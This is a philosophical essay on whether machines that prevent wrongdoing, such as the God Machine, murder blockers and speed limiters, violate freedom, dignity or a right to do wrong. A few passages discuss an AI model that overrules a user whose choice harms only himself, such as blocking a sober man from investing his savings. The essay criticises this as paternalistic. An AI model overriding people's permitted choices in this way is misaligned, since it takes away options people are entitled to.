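*Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) describes the God Machine, a computer that monitors every mental state of every human being and can change those states within nanoseconds, without the person noticing. It acts only to stop grossly immoral behaviour such as murder, torture and rape. When it detects that someone is about to decide on such an act, or has just decided, it makes them change their mind or forget the idea. It does not prevent petty theft or tax evasion. Persson and Savulescu limit it this way because they think interfering with freedom is bad in itself and can be justified only by preventing something worse.

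Suppose a machine reads people's minds and alters them to prevent serious crimes. A man decides to poison his brother for an inheritance, and the machine makes him lose the desire or forget why he came into the kitchen. He attributes this to his conscience or his memory. The machine reads his neighbour's mind just as closely, but it never changes anything there because she has never thought of killing anyone.

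Persson and Savulescu doubt that anyone will ever build the God Machine. They ask whether most people's aversion to the idea can be rationally justified, given that we already approve when police foil a terrorist attack. They also don't claim that the machine would improve anyone's character. They use "moral enhancement" to mean strengthening motives such as sympathy, perhaps with drugs. The God Machine doesn't qualify because it strengthens no motive and only removes the ability to decide on certain acts and carry them out.

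### The freedom to fall

The British bioethicist John Harris had already stated the main objection before the God Machine appeared, in an attack on moral enhancement. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, took his slogan from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Knowing what is good is not the same as doing it. A person gets from one to the other by choosing.
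2. She chooses the good only if she could have failed to.
3. Anything that makes failure impossible therefore takes away the choice.
4. Virtue depends on choice, so it disappears too. "There is no virtue in doing what you must", as Harris puts it.

On this view, a person who can't do wrong is harmless but not good. Harris is happy for society to give people moral, legal and prudential reasons not to do wrong, but he objects to making wrongdoing impossible. He also thinks freedom is at least as precious as life, and hopes he would have the courage not to trade it for survival.

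In a later book, *How to Be Good* (2016), Harris objected that the God Machine would have kept everyone from learning from moral mistakes, and that it should be compared to selling or giving oneself into slavery. Persson and Savulescu answer that people could still learn from the lesser wrongs the machine ignores. For example, a boy who steals from a friend can find out what betrayal does to a friendship. They think it is better for someone never to learn whatever torturing a child might teach him. They are surely right, since hardly anyone learned not to murder by committing a murder.

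Persson and Savulescu respond to the comparison with slavery by arguing that the machine removes only a small share of what people can do. A master may decide where a slave lives, what work he does and whether he can marry, but the machine controls none of these. They compare the machine to a social contract, under which people accept laws that restrict them without becoming slaves. This response addresses how much the machine prevents, but not how much power it would have over the people it watches.

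### An idle mechanism and a locked room

In the main reply to Harris, Persson and Savulescu dispute the second step of his argument. They use a kind of example that the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt invented in 1969. A woman weighs the reasons for and against an act and decides to do the right thing. She does not know that a mechanism in her brain would have made her decide this way if she had been about to decide on something wrong. The mechanism never runs, because she makes the right decision by herself. She could not have decided otherwise, yet she decided for the same reasons as a person without the mechanism, so it is hard to see why she deserves less praise.

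Persson and Savulescu conclude that responsibility depends on what actually led to a decision, not on what would have happened if things had gone differently. If so, people can be responsible even when they could not have done otherwise, contrary to the principle of alternate possibilities. The neighbour who never thinks of killing is then just as good a person with the God Machine running as without it.

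Harris replied that the woman with the mechanism is like someone in a room she doesn't know is locked, who certainly isn't free to leave. Persson and Savulescu agree that the person in the room can't leave, but they argue that she stays freely because the lock has no effect on her thinking. They also imagine that she has no idea whether the door is locked and could check, but doesn't bother because she wants to stay anyway. They say it would be peculiar if whether she stays freely then depended on a fact she freely chose not to find out.

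The locked room example comes from John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, and Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, uses Locke's verdict against the machine's defenders. Locke thought the man in the room stays voluntarily but "is not at liberty not to stay". This seems right, and it means that each side is right about something different. How the man came to stay determines whether he stayed freely, but he was free to leave only if the door was unlocked. Frankfurt's example supports the claim that people who behave well under the machine can still be virtuous, but it doesn't show that they have lost no liberty.

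Harris has sometimes said that liberty was his concern all along. In *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* (2017), the Oxford philosopher Jonathan Pugh quotes Harris's *How Narrow the Strait!* (2014): "The issue is not praiseworthiness; it is liberty". This is hard to reconcile with Harris's earlier remark that virtue vanishes along with freedom, but it makes his position harder to refute.

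Harris argues through several examples that people can lose a liberty without ever noticing. Officials secretly cancel a woman's passport, but she never tries to travel. A dying man hoards painkillers in case he wants to end his life, the machine replaces them with sugar pills, and he dies naturally without finding out. The machine deletes Harris's knowledge of Italian while he sleeps, and he never again has occasion to speak it.

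These examples do establish that an ability can be worth having even if its owner never uses it. But travelling and speaking Italian are things that people are entitled to do, and many would say the same of deciding when to die. The examples don't show that the neighbour loses anything of value when she loses an ability to torture that she would never use and has no right to use. (The painkillers are also an odd choice, because suicide is not one of the acts that Persson and Savulescu say the machine would stop.)

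Harris also accused them of giving up the principle that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what she cannot do. They reply that the principle only requires people to be able to do their duty. Someone who ought to stay in a room must be able to stay, whether or not she can leave. Likewise, the neighbour ought not to kill, and she is able not to.

Harris had argued for a tighter link, claiming that "ought implies can" is incompatible with determinism, the view that earlier events fix everything that happens, and that if determinism is false then people do have alternatives. But Persson and Savulescu point out that he also says in the same book that some version of compatibilism is probably right. Compatibilists hold that free will and determinism can both be true, and they can read "can" in a way that makes "ought implies can" compatible with determinism. On this point,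 at least, Persson and Savulescu have the stronger argument.

### The man whose mind it changes

Frankfurt's example applies to the neighbour but not to the poisoner. By Persson and Savulescu's own test, what matters is what actually led to his decision, and a computer led to it. He had weighed his reasons and reached a conclusion, which the machine then replaced. He didn't spare his brother freely, and he deserves no credit for it. Robert Sparrow's *Better Living Through Chemistry* notes that Savulescu and Persson themselves accept that biomedical interventions reduce people's freedom when they make people act differently from how they were initially inclined to act.

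So the Frankfurt argument supports the machine only in the case of people who wouldn't have committed serious crimes anyway. For the people it does stop, the machine's defenders have to argue that preventing the crime is worth the loss of freedom.

The argument also relies on people not knowing about the machine. The woman in the locked room thinks as she would in an open one because she doesn't know about the lock. A machine that governed a whole society could hardly stay secret, especially if an elected assembly reviewed it, as Persson and Savulescu later suggested. Young (2020), in *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, argues that people who knew about the machine seemingly could not justify praising anyone, themselves included, for refraining from a grossly immoral act.

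This hardly matters to the neighbour, who has never had to restrain herself. It would matter to a father who for years has wanted to kill the man who hurt his daughter. Without the machine, if he gives up the idea, he knows that he gave it up himself. With it, he could never be sure whether he had mastered his anger or the machine had removed it, even if the machine had never acted on him.

### Weighing the victims

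For people like the poisoner, the case for the machine rests on the harm to their victims. Persson and Savulescu think that any good in freely committing an atrocity is tiny compared with the harm, and they deny that a right to autonomy covers such acts. David DeGrazia, another philosopher who supports moral enhancement, warns against exaggerating the value of freedom, because moral behaviour is extremely important regardless of how free it is. His remark appears in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a 2014 review of the debate.

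Many religious thinkers, by contrast, have long argued that a good and all-powerful God permits evil because the freedom to do evil is worth the terrible harm that results. Tom Douglas (2013) points out in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* that if they are right, one might expect the more general freedom to be immoral to be worth the resulting harm too. Persson and Savulescu answer with Ivan Karamazov, the Dostoevsky character who tells his brother about a couple's abuse of their small daughter and asks why anyone should have to know good and evil if it requires such suffering.

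Ivan's question is a good one, and people's conduct suggests that most share his view. Hardly anyone who accepts the religious argument would stand by during a murder out of respect for the murderer's freedom. Harris insists that liberty should take priority even in such cases, but his examples mostly involve people losing the freedom to do things they had every right to do.

### Forbidden or impossible

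Savulescu and Persson argued in 2012 that people aren't free to commit serious crimes even now, because the law forbids them, and that the machine would just make these crimes impossible. By 2016 they had refined this argument by distinguishing permission from ability. The law removes only permission, since people can still break it and risk punishment, while the machine removes the ability as well. They accept that this may be a greater interference, but think the horror of the acts justifies it.

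A person can have permission to do something without being able to do it, as when a man with no money is allowed to buy a yacht. The poisoner is able to kill his brother but isn't permitted to. As long as he lacks only permission, he chooses whether to obey, and if he does obey, something about him explains it, even if it is only a fear of prison.

If the God Machine never made mistakes, it would be hard to say that it seriously wronged a man by making him unable to kill his brother. He had no right to kill him, and his brother would live. But being able to break a rule also protects people against bad rules and against mistakes in applying good ones. A woman about to shoot a hostage-taker looks much like a murderer until someone works out why she is doing it. If the law wrongly forbids the shooting, she can still shoot and defend herself in court. The God Machine would stop her if it made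 the same mistake. The hostages would then die, and she may not even remember that she meant to save them.

Harris doubts that any machine could make such distinctions reliably. He says a machine worthy of the name would have to think for itself, so its makers could not count on it to follow their program. He imagines it deciding that the pleasures of the eye and the flesh lead people into temptation, and then engineering all future children to be blind and incapable of sexual pleasure. The example is far-fetched, but it illustrates a real difficulty, because telling murder from justified killing takes judgement, and the more judgement a machine exercises, the harder it is to guarantee what it will do.

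Liberal states sometimes remove people's ability to offend. Pugh mentions preventive detention, which lets a state keep holding prisoners who have served their sentences if assessors consider them likely to offend again. It is controversial, but few people think that locking up a dangerous man is wrong just because it makes his crimes impossible. Detention, however, applies to particular people for stated reasons, while the God Machine would apply to everyone from birth.

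The machine would block very few acts, but to find them it would have to read every thought anyone had, so it is misleading to say that it restricts people only slightly. Persson and Savulescu reply that nobody accuses an all-knowing God of violating the right to privacy, so perhaps there is no such right. This is not very persuasive, because people would build the machine and might later reprogram it, and those who are comfortable with God knowing their thoughts don't believe either is true of God.

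### Stopping the hand or changing the mind

Pugh thinks much of this dispute is confused because the two sides mean different things by freedom. He distinguishes freedom of action, the freedom to perform an act, from freedom of choice, the freedom to decide what to do. Philosophers often discuss the latter as freedom of the will. Harris switches between the two, writing sometimes about what people can do and sometimes about what they can choose.

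Pugh illustrates the difference with *A Clockwork Orange*, Anthony Burgess's novel about a violent young man called Alex. The authorities put Alex through the "Ludovico technique", a brutal course of aversion therapy. Afterwards, when he starts to form an intention to hurt someone, he becomes too sick to go through with it. The prison chaplain complains that Alex has lost the power of moral choice. Pugh agrees with another philosopher, John McMillan, that the chaplain is mistaken, because Alex still chooses violence and only fails to carry it out. Pugh then imagines a revised technique that does take away Alex's freedom of choice, by altering his emotions so that he never decides to hurt anyone.

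The murder blocker from the test cases belongs with the original technique, and the God Machine with the revised one.

| Intervention | What it stops | Can the person still decide to attack? | Does he know something stopped him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder blocker | The act | Yes | Yes |
| Ludovico technique | The act, through nausea | Yes | Yes |
| Revised Ludovico technique | The decision | No | Not necessarily |
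| God Machine | The decision, just before or just after he makes it | Not for more than an instant | No |

On Pugh's most charitable reading of Harris, the two freedoms can't be valued separately, because people are responsible only if their decisions make a real difference to the world. When the God Machine is running, the brother survives whatever anyone decides. Pugh connects this with Aristotle, who thought that a flourishing life consists of virtuous activity, not merely a virtuous character. If nobody's restraint makes any difference, even people who have no wish to do wrong lose part of a good life. This would explain why Harris values the freedom to fall so highly.

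Pugh has several doubts about this, and the most damaging is that crimes also destroy people's chances of flourishing. Aristotle thought a good life needed friends and other external goods, which violent people can take away. The neighbour may also still be responsible for refraining, because it is up to her whether she refrains by herself or the machine makes her, even if nobody dies either way.

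The reading would also apply to a politician with an excellent bodyguard. If nobody in the crowd can kill the politician, her survival doesn't depend on their restraint. But it would be strange to say that the bodyguard has deprived the crowd of part of a good life.

Christoph Bublitz, a legal scholar whose views Pugh discusses, thinks we should stop a murder even though this restricts the murderer's freedom of action, but he regards interference with people's freedom of choice as deeply problematic. This looks like a better place to draw the line. A man whom the murder blocker stops still has his own mind. He can be furious or ashamed, and he can insist that the machine misclassified what he was doing. The poisoner can't object in this way after the God Machine intervenes, because he no longer holds the view he would have defended.

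### Little Alex

The philosopher Michael Hauskeller has developed a similar thought, the "Little Alex" problem, named after Burgess's character. Treatment makes Alex harmless, yet many readers feel that the people who treated him did wrong. According to Pugh, Hauskeller's explanation is that people who engineer how someone else thinks and feels gain control over him.

Drawing on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, Hauskeller argues that people who try to change each other's minds by talking treat each other as equals, because each can ask the other for reasons and reject them. A technician who adjusts someone's brain doesn't have to give reasons. Hauskeller fears that if such engineering became normal, people might stop seeing each other as free and equal, and human beings would become a means of achieving morality. If he is right, the freedom at stake could matter more than preventing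 even serious harm, because morality depends on it.

An objection based on control also avoids a problem with Harris's objection. Persson and Savulescu point out that women tend to be more sympathetic than men without being any less free. This would be puzzling if being unlikely to do wrong made a person less free. Hauskeller can say that a person's freedom depends on how they came to have their dispositions. A woman who is kind by nature is not under anyone's control, but a man made kind by the state may be.

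John Danaher, an Irish legal philosopher, argues in *Moral Freedom and Moral Enhancement* (2018) that the Little Alex argument assumes moral freedom is good in itself. He thinks it is more likely to be an "axiological catalyst", something that raises the value of other goods without being one of them. For example, a gift of money means more if the giver could have kept the money. If she does keep it, it is hard to find any good in her freedom to give it away.

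Comparing two murders makes the idea more plausible. One killer has full control of himself, and the other kills because a brain tumour has destroyed his self-control. Most people would say that the first murder is simply worse, but if moral freedom were good in itself, there would be something good about the first that the second lacked. On Danaher's view, then, with the God Machine we would lose whatever extra worth freedom gives to refraining from atrocities, which is a small loss compared with a life. Danaher also doubts that moral enhancement would undermine freedom.

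His answer is convincing against anyone who prizes the ability to do evil, but less so against the complaint about control. If someone secretly rewrites a man's decisions, he may have a claim against her even if the world is better afterwards, just as a patient may have a claim against a doctor who operates successfully without consent. Freedom being only a catalyst doesn't remove that claim, though preventing a murder might override it.

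Pugh raises a different difficulty, starting from the philosopher Neil Levy's parity principle that we should judge interventions in the mind by their costs and benefits, however they work. After studies suggested that a particular shade of pink reduces aggression, an American naval prison painted its holding cells that colour for a time, without reasoning with the prisoners or asking their consent, and violent confrontations declined. The studies are old, but the argument doesn't depend on whether they were right.

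Pink paint also bypasses people's reason, so if doing that threatens humanity's whole moral outlook, the paint threatens it too, which is absurd. If the paint is acceptable because it does little damage to freedom, critics need to explain why a drug or a machine does more. Pugh concludes that critics face a dilemma, because the freedom they defend must be important enough to outweigh serious harm to others, but not so important that it would condemn things we already do without much worry.

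Critics of the God Machine can answer this more easily than critics of the drugs that Pugh mainly has in mind. Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel, another legal scholar, argue that people have most control over influences they can perceive. A prisoner can see the walls, and if someone tells him what the colour is for, he can allow for it. The paint makes violence a little less likely, whereas the God Machine reverses a particular decision, and the person can't resist this or even know it has happened.

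### Could anyone decide to do what the machine prevents?

Young has a more basic doubt about whether the God Machine is intelligible at all, given what philosophers usually say about how beliefs and desires lead to intentions, and intentions to acts. On a common view, a man intends to poison his brother because he wants him dead and believes the poison will kill him. This is a problem for the machine in a society that knows about it. If the man believes the machine makes murder impossible, he can probably only wish his brother were dead. It is doubtful whether he can intend to kill him, any more than he can intend to jump over the moon.

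It is also unclear what the machine should change. If it deletes the intention but leaves the man's hatred and greed, he will presumably form the same intention again a moment later, and the machine will have to keep deleting it. If it also removes the hatred and greed, it interferes with far more than a single decision. Making him forget his plan works only until something reminds him of the inheritance.

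This casts doubt on the idea that a machine could remove a few terrible acts without changing anything else in people's minds. It doesn't show that the machine is impossible, since a person might not believe that it works, or might hope that it would miss them.

The same problem affects the original story's option for "Freedom Lovers", who enrol in a moral enhancement course so that the machine never has to intervene. Young questions their reasons for enrolling and thinks Savulescu and Persson define "complete freedom" too stringently. He also notes that it remains contested whether anyone could be completely free with the machine running, since even an enhanced Freedom Lover would have no alternative to refraining from serious crimes.

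### Which machines the objection reaches

Sparrow argues that the God Machine takes away people's freedom altogether, whether or not it changes their decisions. He relies on the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit, who describes a slave whose master is kind and never interferes with him. Pettit thinks the slave is unfree because he can do as he likes only because his master lets him. Sparrow argues that everyone under the God Machine, including the neighbour, is in the slave's position, since the techniques that stop a murderer's decision could also control people's motives in general.

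Sparrow's argument goes too far if it means that any great power over people enslaves them, because a police force could also do terrible things to citizens who obey the law. Their freedom depends on whether they can keep that power in check. But Sparrow has found what was right in Harris's comparison with slavery. Persson and Savulescu answered the comparison by counting the acts the machine prevents, but a slave whose lenient master restricts him very little is still a slave.

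The strength of Sparrow's objection to a real machine depends on what else the machine could do. A mechanical device that caps a car's speed at a fixed limit can't do anything else to the driver, but a device that takes its limits from a remote server can enforce any new limit its operator sends. The objection becomes stronger as a system's powers become more general and easier to change, even if the system has so far done only good.

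A murder blocker that only physically stops the attacker largely avoids the objection from autonomy. The attacker loses an option he had no right to take, and the blocker doesn't tamper with his mind. The remaining worries are its mistakes and how closely it has to watch people. If the blocker prevented as many murders as the God Machine, there would be little reason to prefer the God Machine. Young mentions one advantage of intervening earlier, that the intended victim never learns that someone he knows wanted to kill him. This advantage is doubtful, because a man whose brother has tried to poison him would probably rather know.

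The speed-limiting car burdens people more, since drivers sometimes need to accelerate out of danger. Persson and Savulescu designed the God Machine to ignore minor wrongs because they thought preventing those was not worth the interference, so their argument does not support machines that prevent every small offence. Because speeding can kill, the case for the limiter is stronger than the case for a machine that prevents littering, but its supporters need figures for the lives it would save.

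The user whom the assistant overrules could harm only himself. Stopping the poisoner was justified because it protected someone else, but that reason does not apply here, and the user loses an option he is entitled to take. The assistant at least refuses openly, so he knows what it has done and can argue with it.

The real systems most like the God Machine may be the data-driven programs that Lucy and Hildebrandt worry about, which adapt people's surroundings without their noticing. These programs are far weaker, and nobody uses them to prevent murders by changing people's thoughts. But the strongest form of the autonomy objection still applies to them, because they can influence what people decide without giving them a reason they could reject. Few of these programs prevent anything bad enough to outweigh that objection.

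## Does preventing wrongdoing by design offend human dignity?

A murder blocker that only restrains the attacker largely avoids the objection from autonomy, but people might still find it undignified to live with one. They might complain that prevention takes away their chance to act well, or that whoever installed the machine must have a low opinion of them. Either complaint can hold without the other. A device that nobody knows about can't insult anyone, though it may still take away a chance to do right. A shop that posts a sign reading "only two schoolchildren at a time" prevents very little theft but insults every child who reads it.

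### The chance to do right

In *From Erewhon to AlphaGo*, Brownsword asks whether human dignity gives us a reason to destroy our machines, as a people did in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel. He concludes that it gives us a reason to be cautious, but not to destroy them.

In his account, human beings are distinctive because they can see why doing the right thing matters and act on it. They express their dignity when they freely choose to do what they judge to be right, for the right reason. The account does not specify what is right. One person may think dignity gives people a right to choose when they die, and another that it gives them a duty not to, but both can accept that people should be free to make moral judgements and act on them.

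People can only do this in the right circumstances, so regulators have to preserve those circumstances. Brownsword sets out three conditions that any community of moral agents needs:

1. Human existence: people need an environment that can support them, along with food, water, shelter, medical care and protection against assault.
2. Agency: people must be able to choose their own ends, work out how to reach them, follow rules and form a sense of who they are. They also need enough trust in others to make plans.
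3. Moral development: people need to learn how to judge what is right, and they need opportunities to act on their judgement.

The first condition can hold without the second. If machines enslaved humanity and kept a few healthy humans in a zoo, those humans would survive but would not run their own lives. The third can fail even in a comfortable society. In B.F. Skinner's utopian novel *Walden Two*, the children behave well but don't seem to have any choice about it, which worries Brownsword.

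He doesn't treat the three conditions as ordinary interests for politicians to balance against others. He thinks regulators should reject as unreasonable any proposal in a democratic debate to use machines in a way that might damage one of these conditions. They should also act before the evidence is complete, because an unnecessary precaution only means losing some benefit, whereas failing to take a necessary one could damage something that everything else depends on.

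That argument is persuasive when only one of the conditions is at stake. It is much less helpful for a murder blocker, which might weaken the third condition but would certainly strengthen the first. Leaving the blocker off endangers the people it would have saved.

### John Doe's plane ticket

Brownsword tests his account on machines that predict and prevent crime. In one example, software profiles everyone who tries to buy an airline ticket, and it refuses John Doe a ticket from London to New York because it rates him as too high a risk. If he would have tried to bring down the plane, it is hard to see who could reasonably object. But it is hard to see how anyone could call the refusal fair if the prediction is wrong or relies on data about people who merely resemble him.

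Greater accuracy would make such refusals fairer, but Brownsword thinks it would not answer the first complaint. Even a system that never made a mistake would leave people unable to do wrong, and so unable to choose freely to do right.

This complaint is stronger in Doe's case than when a murder blocker stops an attacker with his arm raised, because a machine that intervenes earlier takes away more chances to refrain. The attacker has already had a chance and didn't take it. Doe might still have lost his nerve at the gate, or thought of the other passengers and gone home.

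Brownsword adds several objections based on individual rights. One comes from the legal scholar Nicola Lacey, who warns that new technologies could revive the old practice of holding people responsible for their character. In modern criminal law, responsibility depends mostly on whether someone understood what he was doing and could control it. Using a risk score makes it depend instead on what kind of person he is.

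Another objection concerns judging a person by information about other people. Brownsword describes a man whose application for credit fails because somebody who used to live at his address didn't repay loans. In 1991, an English tribunal considered similar facts and accepted that such data might help lenders predict who will repay, but ruled that using it was unfair to the individual. A court that kept a man in prison on similar grounds would do him a much greater wrong.

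Officials may also care more about one kind of error than the other. The American legal scholar Andrea Roth argues that when they adopt such machines to improve accuracy, they typically want to miss fewer guilty people. Brownsword suggests that those who care about individual rights might insist that a machine wrongly flag no more people than human judgement does. A community could then plausibly accept some errors to protect potential victims. He doesn't claim that this settles the matter for Doe, who may be innocent and still can't fly.

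### Is a locked door already a problem?

Brownsword concedes that centuries of locks and safes have not destroyed moral life, and he asks why smarter devices should be any different. He gives two reasons they might be. First, a householder who fits a lock acts alone, whereas a state could coordinate prevention across a whole society. Second, differences of degree can matter, which he illustrates with water that heats gradually but is not comfortable at every temperature.

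A locked door raises the problem on a small scale. Someone who walks past a locked house can't take much credit for not going in. But he can still return a wallet he finds on the pavement, or tell a cashier that she has given him too much change. He could also still burgle the house by breaking a window. A single lock or speed limiter therefore does very little damage. Many such devices together could do damage, but no single regulator is responsible for their combined effect, and each agency can truthfully say that its own device leaves people plenty of moral choices.

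There is good reason to think that design could prevent a large number of wrongs before anything important was lost. *Revisiting the Right to Do Wrong* (2017) argues that people can make morally significant choices and develop their characters as long as some of the acts open to them are morally better than others. The argument concerns rights, but it also applies to machines that prevent wrongdoing. Criminal law covers only a small part of morality, so even if nobody could commit a crime, a man could still choose whether to visit his lonely mother or make an excuse, and whether to take the credit for a colleague's work.

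Persson and Savulescu argued that people under the God Machine could still learn from lesser wrongs, which suggests that preventing minor wrongs may do the most harm to moral development. A machine that stopped every lie and petty theft would save few people from serious harm and would take away most of the situations in which people learn to behave well.

People could also lose this practice without any prevention. Brownsword borrows an imaginary sales representative called Diana from Mireille Hildebrandt. Software runs Diana's home, car and office, and he asks what would happen if she also let it settle her moral dilemmas. He would accept an assistant that prompts her to ask moral questions, but thinks one that offers moral advice may go too far. This seems too strict, since people have long taken advice from friends and priests without giving up their own judgement. The danger is that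 Diana starts following the advice without thinking about it first.

### Who may use a technological fix?

Brownsword distinguishes two positions on how far the first complaint extends. "Unrestricted moralists" want people to do right for the right reason in everything, including not killing one another. They dislike even cameras and DNA databases, because people who behave well out of fear of being caught may stop thinking about why they should behave well. "Restricted moralists" apply this ideal fully only to conduct that doesn't threaten the basic conditions of life and agency, so they don't necessarily object if a machine protects those conditions. Brownsword leaves the choice open.

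The restricted view is much more plausible for murder. Suppose laws against killing have failed to protect people in some city and a blocker would succeed. An unrestricted moralist has to say that the city should still rely on its residents' consciences, even though some of them would be killed.

Speeding is a less clear case, because most people who break the limit don't hurt anyone. A woman who slows down outside a school because she is thinking of the children does something good. A speed limiter would keep her from going any faster even if she never thought of them. But this removes one of the many ways she can be considerate. She still has to decide whether to drive below the limit on ice and whether to stop for an old man waiting to cross.

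It could also stop her from rushing an injured cyclist to hospital, and Brownsword argues that self-driving vehicles might need an override for such emergencies. He also discusses a stranger proposal, letting passengers override the vehicle's moral settings so that they keep the opportunity to do wrong. He admits this would be risky, but thinks a community anxious to preserve moral choice might take it seriously.

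European speed assistance already lets drivers override it, so it satisfies both proposals. But emergencies are a far better reason for an override than giving drivers the chance to be good. The cyclist benefits from an override that gets him to hospital, whereas a pedestrian hit by a speeding driver gains nothing from the driver having had a choice.

### Treating citizens as unable to run their own lives

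The second complaint is about what prevention implies about the people it restrains. The political philosopher Jonathan Quong develops it as an objection to paternalism. Quong told Marshall in *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection* that a person acts paternalistically when he tries to benefit someone partly because he doubts that she would decide well if left alone. He then treats her as unable, at least in that situation, to pursue her own plan of life. Quong thinks this is presumptively wrong because competent adults have equal moral status as free people. The presumption doesn't cover young children, and strong enough reasons can defeat it.

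This definition is broader than Gerald Dworkin's because it doesn't require interference with liberty. Quong would apply it to many government subsidies. If the state pays people to visit a nature reserve because it doubts that they would otherwise appreciate nature, it doesn't restrict their liberty but still shows a low opinion of their judgement.

Quong uses an imaginary technology to argue that other liberals' objections to paternalism are incomplete. Joseph Raz opposes coercing people for their own good, partly because a prison sentence takes away good options along with bad ones. But suppose a government could hypnotise people so that they never thought of watching Michael Bay's films. Nobody would go to prison, and every good option would remain. Quong told Marshall that this would be profoundly illiberal, yet Raz's argument doesn't seem to rule it out.

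The hypnosis example isn't quite fair to Raz, who also objects to manipulation. A television openly designed not to play the films is a better example. Its owner faces no threat, nobody has tampered with his mind, and he loses only an option that we can assume is worthless. He may still reasonably ask why anyone thought he needed it. Prevention by design can remove a single bad option much more precisely than prison can, so liberals whose argument relies on the crudeness of punishment will have fewer and fewer grounds to object to it.

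Quong's objection applies directly to the assistant that won't let a sober man invest his savings. It doesn't apply to the murder blocker, because its builders needn't think the attacker is bad at pursuing his own interests. It applies to the speed-limiting car only to the extent that legislators want to protect drivers from themselves.

### Laws that judge nobody in particular

In *Paternalism at a Distance*, Turner (2024) denies that any of this diminishes people's moral status. Everyone makes mistakes, so believing that someone is making one doesn't imply that they can't reason. Equal moral status doesn't depend on equal ability either. If it did, people could hardly have it, since some plainly have better judgement than others. If the evidence shows that someone's judgement is poor, Turner finds it hard to see how believing this, or acting on it, could deny their moral status.

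Turner thinks the real danger is to people's social status, meaning how others see them and how they see themselves. If a policy singles out some citizens as needing help that others don't, their neighbours may start to look down on them, especially in a society that is already very unequal. Politicians may also feel contempt for the people they claim to help. Turner regards these problems as serious, but they depend on people's attitudes, which can change.

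Quong thinks a friend's paternalism is easier to justify than the state's, because a friend knows the person well, while the state treats everyone as if they needed its help. Turner replies that treating everyone alike makes the state's paternalism less insulting. Legislators who make seat belts compulsory expect that some drivers would otherwise be careless, but they don't know which ones, so they aren't judging anyone in particular.

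Turner illustrates this with two anonymous letters. In the first, a stranger encloses a free ticket to a nature park and explains that she is posting tickets through random letterboxes because people in general don't appreciate nature enough. The recipient finds this odd. In the second, the writer explains that she knows the recipient and has noticed that he, in particular, fails to appreciate nature, and she includes enough detail to prove it. The second writer is much better informed, and her letter is far more objectionable.

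General laws are like the first letter. Turner argues that people can experience them as part of the landscape, like a hill they have to walk around, because nobody put the obstacle there for them personally. He adds that "the state doesn't drink Coke or wear seatbelts", so the state in the abstract has no temptations of its own and can't consider itself more prudent than its citizens.

His point about insult is convincing, but a general law can wrong people without insulting them. A motorcyclist who has thought carefully about the risk and prefers to ride without a helmet still has a complaint, even if Parliament didn't have him in mind. Quong has a separate argument that covers this case. Someone might do better to learn chess than to watch repeats of a sitcom, and she might manage it if she obeyed her aunt. But that doesn't give her aunt authority over how she spends her evenings, even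 if the aunt is right and entirely tactful.

### When the machine knows whom it is judging

Turner argues that general laws insult people less because they judge nobody in particular, and he accepts that policies aimed at particular groups tend to lose this advantage. He doesn't discuss AI, but if he is right, a machine that tailors its restrictions to each person loses it too. A system that studies one man's spending, sleep and driving, and then restricts him because of what it finds, judges him individually, and does so again every day.

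However, tailoring would partly answer Quong's complaint about bluntness, because the machine could leave careful people alone. A designer therefore has to choose between two kinds of disrespect: a uniform rule that restricts many people who don't need it, or a tailored rule that restricts fewer people but implies that each one's own judgement is the problem.

One might object that nobody is judging him. The second letter hurts because an acquaintance wrote it. If software adjusts a man's spending limit and no human reads his file, nobody can look down on him, and the software has no willpower of its own to compare with his. This objection answers the worry about contempt, at least as long as nobody opens the file.

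It doesn't restore the distance, though. Turner also argues that people want to decide for themselves who gets to know them well, and that few want that kind of relationship with the state. A detailed file exists whether or not anyone has opened it. Restrictions can also reveal private facts about people to those around them. If a man's card doesn't work at a bar where all his friends' cards do, they will guess why.

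A limiter that applies the same speed limits in every new car is as impersonal as a seat belt law. One that holds a driver to a lower speed because he has been convicted of dangerous driving singles him out, but for something he did. It would be much worse if the lower speed were based on his age, his address or the driving of people who resemble him. He could then make both Brownsword's complaint about other people's data and Turner's complaint about being singled out. And since the limiter mainly protects others, it would imply that he is a danger to them, which most people would find more hurtful than the suggestion that they are careless about their own safety.

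The murder blocker presents a harder choice between monitoring everyone and monitoring only people whom a program rates as violent. If it monitors everyone, nobody is singled out as a suspect, as with an airport metal detector that every passenger walks through. But everyone is then under surveillance. If it monitors only those rated violent, most citizens keep their privacy, but the rest are labeled violent, some of them wrongly.

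### A right to do wrong

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in *A Right to Do Wrong* (1981) that people can have a right to do things that are morally wrong. The claim is consistent because an act's wrongness is a reason for the person not to do it, while his right to do it means that others must not interfere. If a rich man spends his whole bonus on himself while his brother can't afford to heat his flat, he may be acting badly, but he has a right to spend his own money that way.

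Class notes from Pomona College distinguish the article's weak claim, that there can be a right to do wrong, from its strong claim, that there must be one, given the nature of rights. Rights are general in that they protect a person's choice over some area of life. If the right to vote covered only votes for good candidates, somebody would have to approve each vote before it counted, and the voter would no longer be choosing. In *The Right to Do Wrong*, Muñoz sums up Waldron's thought as the claim that rights wouldn't really protect autonomy if they covered only harmless choices, such as between chocolate and vanilla ice cream.

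Critics deny that autonomy requires a right to do wrong. *Revisiting the Right to Do Wrong* argues that people can shape their own lives by choosing among permissible options, and traces belief in the right to a principle of caution. *Defending the Right to Do Wrong* argues that such objections show, at most, that autonomy supports the right less strongly or less often than its defenders suppose.

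This disagreement matters more once machines can enforce rules cheaply. If we leave people alone only because officials often misjudge what is wrong, a more accurate machine would weaken the case for doing so, but accuracy makes no difference if we leave them alone because the choice is theirs. Much meanness and disloyalty is legal, and nobody has had to say exactly why, since policing it would have been too expensive anyway.

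The right to do wrong that Waldron defends protects people against interference, but not against criticism. Friends may tell the rich man that he is selfish, and his brother may stop speaking to him. The right is also not a special objection to prevention by design, because a fine for selfish spending would violate it just as a blocked bank card would. Unlike Brownsword's argument, Waldron's is about which acts others may stop, whatever means they use.

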